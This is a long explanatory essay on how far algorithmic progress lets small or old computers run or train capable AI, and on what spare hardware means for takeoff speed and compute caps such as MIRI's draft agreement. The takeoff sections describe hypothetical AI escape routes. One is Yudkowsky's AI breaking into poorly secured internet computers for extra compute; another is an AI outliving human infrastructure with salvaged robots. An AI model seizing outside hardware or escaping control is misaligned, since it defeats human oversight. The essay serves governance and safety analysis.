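Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, that a company wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a long and expensive training run. A company can therefore do more research while making its final run smaller. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that the total used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

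Anthropic's figures look similar. At the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between about $120 million and $560 million. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. Much of that pays for serving customers, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of discovery. Still, it suggests that the size of the final run is a poor guide to what a company needs to produce it.

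Critics of the small-computer claim can argue that people learn which ideas work by trying them, and that they try more when computing is cheap. The basic method for training AlexNet was about 25 years old by 2012, but researchers had not known how well it would work on a large network because trying one was too expensive.

The spending also fits the other side's case. If most of the money goes into finding the recipe, then someone who is given the recipe should need far less, which is the point of sending the papers back. Denain and Wu looked for this effect among the Chinese companies, which can learn from rumours and from the leaders' publications and model outputs. Followers should be able to skip experiments and put a bigger share of their spending into final training. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.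 Three companies are too few to settle the question.

Heavy spending on experiments also does not prove that there was no cheaper way to learn the same things. A company with a million chips has little reason to spend a year on a theory that would make half its experiments unnecessary. Deep learning developed while computing became cheaper every year, and no large, well-funded community has seriously tried to get the same results on fixed hardware.

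### Which kinds of "suffice" survive

The evidence is strongest against the claim that a home computer from the 1990s or 2000s could *train* a human-level mind. Every system with broad abilities has needed far more computation than such a machine could supply in a lifetime, and by the estimates used here, so does a child's brain. The claim therefore requires a learning method thousands of times as efficient as the best example in nature. It remains possible for a 2008 supercomputer, which might have had enough computing power for a brain-like learner.

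The evidence about discovery is also unfavourable, but weaker. Roadrunner, one of the largest computers of 2008, could have trained AlexNet or the first transformer in an afternoon, so machines of that size could have supported much of the research that followed. People with desktops had decades to find a competitive method and did not. It is therefore unlikely that anyone would have found one soon by thought and small experiments alone, though it is possible that everybody missed one.

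The amount of computation used in training is very weak evidence about whether an old computer could *run* a mind that people designed, as the example of AlexNet on a Pentium shows. It is more useful to look at how small a finished program can be made without losing its abilities. The history of deep learning also doesn't support or undermine Yudkowsky's guess about what a superintelligence could do with a 286, because human researchers did all the work in that history.

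## How fast language models have come to need less computing

If old computers lack only the right program, the hardware needed for any given ability should shrink as people find better methods, and it is shrinking quickly. Whether this supports the claim depends on whether the reduction extends to small machines, and whether it applies to running a model or to training it.

### Measuring better methods

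Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computing it takes to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet's accuracy at recognizing objects in images as the fixed level. By 2019, the best methods could train a network to that level with 1/44 of the computation AlexNet had needed in 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. This is the OpenAI figure that Ngo cited to Yudkowsky.

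Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well models predict the next word in ordinary text. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, though the data were compatible with anything from five to 14 months. Even so, growth in training compute improved the models more than better methods did.

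Newer estimates are higher and even less certain. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index*, which combines many tests into one score, implies that reaching the same ability takes about six times less training compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

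The range is so wide partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that methods improve 244-million-fold a year. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who studied these statistics, pointed out that companies with better methods also tend to have bigger computers. This makes it hard to separate the two effects, and Ho and colleagues' rate could be several times too high.

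Training compute is also no longer a good measure of how much computing an ability requires, because models that reason at length before answering use much more computing each time they run. A commenter made this point on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post that argues for a very high rate of algorithmic progress. For the claim that an old computer could run a mind, the computing needed to run a model is more relevant than the computing needed to train it.

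### Why prices fall 13-fold a year

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of getting a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

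Prices have fallen unevenly, both over time and across tests. TechSpot (2026) noted that the cost of a given score on a difficult mathematics test barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Prices fall fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given level of performance. Two years later, they fall by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

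Roodman and Bye don't say how much of the 13-fold fall comes from cheaper hardware or lower profit margins. In *The Price of Progress*, which covers prices from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) take the cost of a given amount of AI hardware performance to fall by 30% a year. A rough adjustment at that rate reduces the 13-fold fall to about ninefold.

To estimate how much competition lowers prices, *The Price of Progress* compares all models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms compete to run open-weight models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. On the science questions, prices fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open ones; on competition mathematics, they fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. Competition among firms therefore seems to account for a factor of between 1.15 and 2.5 a year.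 If the same holds for Roodman and Bye's data, better methods reduce the cost of running a model four- to eightfold a year. *The Price of Progress* estimates about threefold, with wide margins of error.

Both rates are faster than hardware has ever improved for long. But each is an average over models of very different ability, and the weakest have gained least. In the same data, the price of reaching the highest band of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. After allowing for better hardware, the fall for the lowest band implies that methods improved by about 20% a year. Companies also spend the savings on larger models that produce longer reasoning, so getting the best available score became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

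### Gains that appear only on large computers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether better methods help small machines, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They interpret Ho and colleagues' data as showing that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, they retrained small models with and without them.

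The researchers began with a transformer and replaced its newer parts one at a time with older ones. Most replacements changed the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of network for language before 2017, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Together, all the inventions they tested cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the inventions partly duplicate each other.

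The total stayed below 100 even with generous allowances for inventions they didn't test, such as better training text. They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM, which showed where much of the missing progress might be.

A language model's error has a part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and a part that shrinks with more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the second part with the curves

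transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

where C is the training compute in FLOP. Ten times more compute removes about 19% of the avoidable error from the transformer but only 14% from the LSTM. The LSTM therefore needs a larger and larger multiple of the transformer's compute to keep up.

At the size of 2017's training runs, the transformer was an estimated 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. Extrapolating to a 2023 run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a total gain of a factor of 3,360, of which the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352.

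Another factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers split their compute between larger models and more text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more text. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that both should grow about tenfold. The harm from following the old rule grew with the size of the training run, from little in small runs to a lot in large ones. All the other inventions together contribute only a factor of 2.6.

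For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the computing needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would predict for ten years. The 1996 Pentium could do about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in a year of nonstop work. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM with that much training would predict the next token with about as much uncertainty as a choice among 180 equally likely tokens, compared with 100 for a transformer. Neither model could hold a conversation. Roadrunner could have done 5 × 10²² FLOP in a year at full speed, enough to benefit from nearly all of the progress in methods.

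The experiments stop several orders of magnitude short of 2023's training runs, and small errors in the slopes grow over such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at a compute level they had measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, which might do better with similar effort. The finding of modest gains at small scale, which matters most for old computers, is much more reliable because they measured those gains directly.

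*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large computers as established. It considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute, so 2026's methods would barely help the owner of a 1996 desktop. Like Xu's model, this case leaves open whether good methods for small machines exist, since few researchers have looked for them.

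Better training text is a rival explanation of the missing progress. Beren Millidge (2025) argues for this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it with small experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They compared the effect of switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a much newer model, and the effect of switching from GPT-2's training text to a modern collection. The old text was about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The modern collection draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han say that, on a naive reading, the text accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

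This would favor small machines more, since a small model can also learn from good text. However, people increasingly use large models to choose or write that text, so the small machine would still depend on a large one.

### What small machines can run

Small computers have done much better at running models than at training them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are at most a year behind the best models of any size. A copy of the underlying analysis on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for an RTX 5090. This gaming card sold for under $2,500 and can run models of up to about 40 billion weights. Developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

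Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which has about four billion weights going by its name, runs entirely on a phone. *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, an investor's blog post from 2026, reports that the model matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of two years earlier, on a test of writing short programs. By the post's calculation, the number of weights needed for that score fell 450-fold in 23 months. This implies that GPT-4o had about 1.8 trillion weights, a number OpenAI has never confirmed. Writing short programs also takes little knowledge of the world, so GPT-4o could well remain better at many other things.

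In December 2024, the start-up EXO Labs ran language models on a PC from the 1990s, with Windows 98, a 350 MHz Pentium II and 128 MB of memory. A model with 260,000 weights produced 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million weights produced about one a second. Meta's Llama 3.2, with a billion weights, took nearly two minutes per token, so 100 tokens would have taken about three hours.

The two fast models were trained on short stories in the vocabulary of a small child, and they can write only such stories. The smaller one writes mostly grammatical sentences that soon stop making sense together. The larger one can usually keep a simple plot going for a paragraph, but it can't answer questions or follow instructions. Llama 3.2 can do both, though it makes many mistakes. The demonstration shows that a 1990s PC can carry out the operations of a modern language model, which nobody seriously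 doubted. It also shows that a model small enough to run at a useful speed on such a PC is far from a general mind.

All three speeds correspond to 20 to 30 million FLOP/s, so a real program reaches less than a tenth of the chip's peak speed.

### Distillation

Much of the recent improvement in small models comes from distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns from a large one, the teacher. In ordinary training, a model sees a sentence such as "She poured the coffee into the mug" and learns that "mug" was the right last word. A teacher might instead give "cup" a probability of 50%, "mug" 35% and "sink" 2%. The student adjusts its weights to match these probabilities, so it learns from one sentence that cups and mugs are similar and that people occasionally pour coffee away. In a simpler version, the teacher writes answers or whole documents, and the student trains on them as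 ordinary text. EXO Labs' two fast models were trained on stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, with 40% fewer weights. Training it took 3% of the computation that BERT had needed, but it could not have been made without BERT, and the two together took 103%. Counting only DistilBERT's training would give a gain in efficiency of more than thirtyfold, and Epoch AI warns that many estimates of algorithmic progress leave out the teacher in this way. It also notes that distillation reduces the computation needed for an existing ability but doesn't by itself give developers access to a greater one.

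Distillation is therefore good evidence that a mind could run on a much smaller machine than the one that trained it, but no evidence that the smaller machine could have done the training.

Even without a teacher, developers now spend far more on training a small model than its size suggests. For example, training the four-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on its 36 trillion tokens takes

6 × 4 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP,

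nearly three times as much as GPT-3, which has over 40 times as many weights. Roadrunner would have needed 16 years. Developers accept the expense because they train the model once and millions of people run it. A small machine is able to do more each year partly because large machines do more work in advance.

### Extrapolating to a 2008 desktop

In the 2023 argument over Yudkowsky and Hanson's predictions, both sides agreed that a 2008 desktop could not run a language model. By 2026, such a desktop could run a useful one. Engineers can often compress a model's weights to half a byte each with only a modest loss of quality, so three billion weights take up 1.5 GB of the Core i7 desktop's 2 GB of memory, leaving some room for everything else. Each token takes six billion FLOP, so the i7 could produce at most eight tokens a second. In practice it might produce a few a second, roughly the pace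 of speech, and a long chain of reasoning would take an hour.

A model of that size is still well short of the best ones. The gaming card's lag gives a starting point for estimating when a 2008 desktop could match them. If that lag stays at about a year, then by the end of 2027 a model with 40 billion weights will match the best public models of December 2026. The desktop's three-billion-weight model is 13 times smaller. If the size needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as *The Price of Progress* found for computation, closing that gap will take a further 2.3 years. At 1.7-fold a year, the rate for the price of the weakest models, it will take nearly five. The desktop would then match the December 2026 models some time between 2030 and 2032.

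This would strongly support the weaker forms of the claim. By then, an ordinary computer from 2008 could do much of the work that required a data centre in 2026, though slowly, and the only thing missing in 2008 would have been the program. But the program would match the 2026 models on tests, and those models are not a complete substitute for a capable person. The extrapolation also assumes that the number of weights falls as quickly as the computation does.

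That assumption is doubtful. Much of the saving in computation comes from mixtures of experts, which are models divided into parts, only a few of which are used for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion weights and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. It took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. The i7 could do the arithmetic for it about as fast as for an ordinary model with 3.6 billion weights. But all 21 billion weights have to be stored, and even at half a byte each they take up more than 10 GB.

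The need to store facts sets a firmer limit. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented facts and tested how many they could recall. Well-trained models of many sizes stored about two bits per weight. Storing each weight in one byte did not reduce this capacity, but using half a byte cut it to about 0.7 bits, so a given amount of memory holds more facts at one byte per weight. The table shows how much a model could store at that rate if it could use all of a machine's memory.

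| Machine | Memory | Weights at one byte each | Facts at two bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium desktop, 1996 | 32 MB | 32 million | 8 MB |
| Core i7 desktop, 2008 | 2 GB | 2 billion | 0.5 GB |
| The same, with 12 GB | 12 GB | 12 billion | 3 GB |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2022 | 24 GB | 24 billion | 6 GB |

Byrnes first estimated that an adult knows 10 GB of information, including 1 GB about words, celebrities and insects. At two bits per weight, the ordinary 2008 desktop could hold half of that 1 GB, or a twentieth of the total. Even the RTX 4090 could not hold all 10 GB. A better way of storing facts could fit more than two bits in each weight, but a byte holds only eight bits, so the desktop with 2 GB could never hold more than a fifth of Byrnes's total.

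For the same reason, models can't keep shrinking at this rate for long. If they shrank threefold a year, a model of 40 billion weights would be down to about 680,000 after ten years. At two bits each, these could store 170 kilobytes, less than a third of the text of one book. No improvement in training could make that model hold as many facts as the original. Skills such as arithmetic or grammar may be compressible much further than facts, which would explain why the most impressive reports about small models concern programming and mathematics.

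The desktop could keep its facts on its hard disk and look them up. Disks of several hundred gigabytes were common in 2008, enough for Byrnes's later upper limit of 100 GB. Looking up the date of a battle takes a fraction of a second, and language models already search documents for facts. Lookup works less well for knowledge that a person applies without deciding to look for it, such as a doctor's sense that something about a patient is odd. A disk of that period read about 100 MB a second, so reading 10 GB would take nearly two minutes. The program would need an index or some form of judgement to select what to read, and that would have to fit in memory.

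## What spare hardware would mean for the speed of an AI takeoff

People in this debate argued about how little computing power superhuman AI would need because the answer affects how long a takeoff would last, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It also affects whether governments could control who builds such an AI.

### Shulman and Sandberg on early and late breakthroughs

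Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument by Moravec and others that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The argument is that processing power greater than a brain's will become cheap within a few decades, and that someone will probably write the software within two decades after that. Critics usually doubt the second step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it for human-level AI.

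Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about their conference talk, summarised the evidence on that step. Better hardware had greatly improved chess programs, text processing and computer vision, but better software often seemed to bring bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, yet AI had not improved nearly as much. Perhaps progress depended on rare ideas and on experiments that people had to do one after another. If so, ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't match a thousand working for ten years.

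Shulman and Sandberg then asked what would happen after the breakthrough in each case. If hardware is the limit, the software is ready about as soon as a large enough computer exists. The first human-level AI will need nearly all of the biggest computer its makers can afford, so they will have to wait for more hardware to run a second copy. If software is the limit, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time the researchers find them, their computers will be far more powerful than one AI needs, so they can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version.

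If hardware is the only limit on AI, the breakthrough comes early and leads to gradual growth. If ideas are the limit, the breakthrough comes later and growth is sudden, because spare hardware accumulates every year until then. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

A cluster that does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is at about the lower figure for a large data centre in 2026. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the cluster can run ten thousand copies at once. If a mind needs the full 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the cluster can run only one, and its owner would take about 27 years to reach ten thousand copies, assuming their computing power doubles every two years.

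It's less clear how much ten thousand copies would achieve. If ten thousand human researchers get in each other's way, or have to wait for the same experiments, copies working at human speed would too. If the program allows it, the owner could instead use the same computing power to run a hundred copies that think a hundred times faster. Each would do a century of thinking in a year, though it would still have to wait for experiments that can't be sped up. How sudden the takeoff is therefore depends partly on whether spare hardware can make a single copy think faster.

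### Yudkowsky's overhang in speed

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described unused speed as a subtler kind of hardware overhang. Processors already ran at 2 GHz, while neurons took about 100 steps a second, but nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking. If researchers learned how, the pace of high-level thought on Earth could jump. He suspected a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person even if its total computing power was less than a brain's.

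Language models have used very little of this overhang so far. A model that does 200 large multiplications in a row every 20 milliseconds takes 10,000 steps a second, which is a hundred times the neurons' rate but only 1/200,000 of a 2 GHz clock rate. Each step is a large calculation that keeps a whole chip busy. A mind that ran as a long sequence of small steps could gain much more speed, but nobody has designed one.

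Yudkowsky also thought an AI might find spare hardware outside its owner's building. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly secured computers across the internet. Having 10,000 times more computing power might make the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, but that would still cut the fifty years to five.

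Yudkowsky declined to calculate the course of a takeoff because he expected too many jumps and bottlenecks. One reader objected that this also left him unable to rule out a slow one. He answered that people would experience only a small part of the enormous range of possible speeds as gradual. That is reasonable if nothing ties the AI to human speeds, but another reader pointed out that people would do all the early work of improving it, and that it would depend on them for parts for some time after that.

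### Would the first one fill the biggest cluster?

The usual reply is that the first human-level AI will be very inefficient and barely run on the largest cluster in the world. The size of the overhang depends on how much computing the first working program needs, which may be far more than the best possible program would need. If the first version wastes all but a ten-thousandth of its computing, a cluster that could run ten thousand efficient minds will run only one. A takeoff could therefore come late and still begin smoothly.

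The takeoff wouldn't stay smooth for long, though. If better methods cut the computation each mind needs by a factor of four to eight every year, as they roughly seem to have done for language models, the same cluster would take four to seven years, rather than 27, to reach ten thousand copies. It would take even less time if the AI helped with the research.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes doubts that the first such AI will run on one of the biggest clusters. People experiment far more on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or university group might well find a new algorithm that improves much faster with computing power than today's do. He thinks the group might then try to reach human level on the machines it already had, before rewriting the program for a giant cluster and persuading someone to pay for it.

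AlexNet is a partial precedent for a major advance on existing hardware, since a university group trained it on two gaming cards. But developers increased training compute about a billionfold from AlexNet to the largest models of 2025.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that the brain-like algorithm he has in mind would need 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes puts the calendar time at two years or less and thinks a single training run might be enough. The takeoff he describes doesn't require the AI to improve itself. He compares the algorithm to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it.

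Byrnes considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano. Developers could use extra size, speed and copies to make up for an AI's other weaknesses before it reaches human level, so these advantages would not all arrive at once afterwards. Byrnes replies that something else would then have to hold the AI back for years while still letting it do impressive work, and he can't see what that would be. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so his inability to think of an obstacle is a weak reason for confidence that none exists.

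He also expects people to find the algorithm, using language models as a research tool comparable to a search engine. In 2025 he mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and suggested that the algorithm might be similarly hard to find but simple in hindsight. AI systems have since solved other famous open problems in mathematics, which makes it more plausible that they could find the algorithm too. If they did, the discoverer would probably be a company with an enormous fleet of chips.

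This would put the first such AI on one of the largest clusters, as the usual reply assumes, but the takeoff would not be gradual if the algorithm was efficient. At Byrnes's upper figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per mind, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run about 17 million minds, if memory isn't a bottleneck.

### What follows for controls on hardware

Some people conclude from the overhang argument that AI is safer if it comes sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that an earlier arrival would probably mean a slower takeoff, because less spare computing power would have built up. Sandberg had considered slowing the growth of hardware instead, but doubted that anyone would want that.

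Byrnes thinks it is too late to prevent a hardware overhang. If one RTX 4090 is enough to run a mind, the overhang already exists, since people had apparently bought about 130,000 of these cards by early 2023, mostly for gaming PCs. Slowing chip production now could then still limit the size of the overhang, because ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies.

Limits on large data centres would also become much less effective. Byrnes guesses that tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Knowing where every giant data centre is and what it runs would then help governments only slightly.

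He is also concerned about whether an AI could survive without people. An AI that needs 10,000 high-end chips to control one robot would depend on power stations and chip factories run by people, so it would have a reason to keep those workers alive. An AI that needs only one chip for this might survive with a solar panel and a robot that builds more robots from salvaged parts.

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to estimate how low a cap on hardware would have to be. It rates a Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 KB of memory, as almost certainly safe because a normal human vocabulary wouldn't fit in it. It rates a Cray-1 as probably safe because people have had such machines for half a century without creating human-level AI. McCarthy would not have accepted that reasoning, since he thought nobody knew how to program them to reach that level.

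Because people can connect small computers into large ones, the essay suggests a safety factor of at least a thousand, which puts the limit for desktops well below a Raspberry Pi 4B. That hobbyist's computer does about 13.5 billion FLOP/s, slightly more than an ordinary desktop of 2008. Governments would have to halt production of faster chips and collect the existing ones, and the essay concedes that this might just create a black market.

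### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, has published the most detailed plan for a cap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware to a monitored facility.

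The table applies these limits to several training runs. The last column assumes 16 H100s, each running at a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The first row takes Byrnes's guess that a brain-like AI would need a thousandth of the training compute of 2022's language models and applies it to Google's PaLM, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training run | FLOP | Status under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
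|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of PaLM | 2.5 × 10²¹ | no approval needed | 2 days |
| A human childhood, if the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²² | needs approval | 7 weeks |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | needs approval | 8 months |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | prohibited | 1,000 years |

The hardware limits are therefore very strict for language models like those of 2025, and one critic of the draft thought 16 chips was too few. But they would barely hinder someone who had a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's. They also apply to training, so they would not cover running an already trained AI on a gaming PC. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone has already trained a dangerous AI, governments would need more invasive controls on running it.

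The draft therefore also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold a year. At that rate, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP within six years, and less than 10²² within ten. They write that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that nobody knows whether governments could monitor them, and that such monitoring would be morally undesirable anyway. The computing needed may fall more slowly on household machines, because many past improvements have helped mainly on large computers.

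They worry more about a sudden discovery, since it might come with little warning. They expect alternatives to deep learning to need far less computing, and admit that the agreement "would not be robust to" the success of these alternatives. The restrictions could expand to cover them if they began to look promising.

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same thresholds. Its restricted topics include training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose AI. A technical body would update the limits as methods improve, and in an emergency its director could change them for up to thirty days without the leading countries' approval. MIRI wants to leave most household computing alone. It counts an H100 as three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so the limit of 16 H100s equals roughly 50 to 160 PCs. If the coalition had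 to cut the limit to a third every year, it would reach a single PC in about four years.

The agreement requires that nobody discover, while it lasts, how to run a mind on a home computer, even if the hardware is powerful enough. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's guess that people might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to human-level AI on a 1995 computer. But if Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years for the brain-like algorithm is right, the agreement's success would depend entirely on the research ban.

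Scher and colleagues think the research restrictions could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They propose interviews, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. One of the draft's writers conceded in an online discussion that the team did not yet have good answers about the details. Byrnes considers a ban on experiments with small models so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. He also expects researchers looking for alternatives to language models to present their work as the safer option, and to believe it. Another critic argued that a ban would also slow the research needed to make AI safe.

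Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, defended the plan in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He argued that an agreement can work without catching everybody if it stops the large training runs and a taboo discourages the rest. His example was the genetic engineering of human embryos. Tens of thousands of people could do it, but very few try, and those who get caught lose their funding and reputation.

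A taboo like that could delay the discovery of a small-computer algorithm, because researchers depend on each other's published work. It would offer much less protection afterward. The world can tolerate an occasional scientist who breaks the rule on embryos, but it might not be able to tolerate even one person who ignored the taboo if a gaming PC were enough for a superhuman AI.
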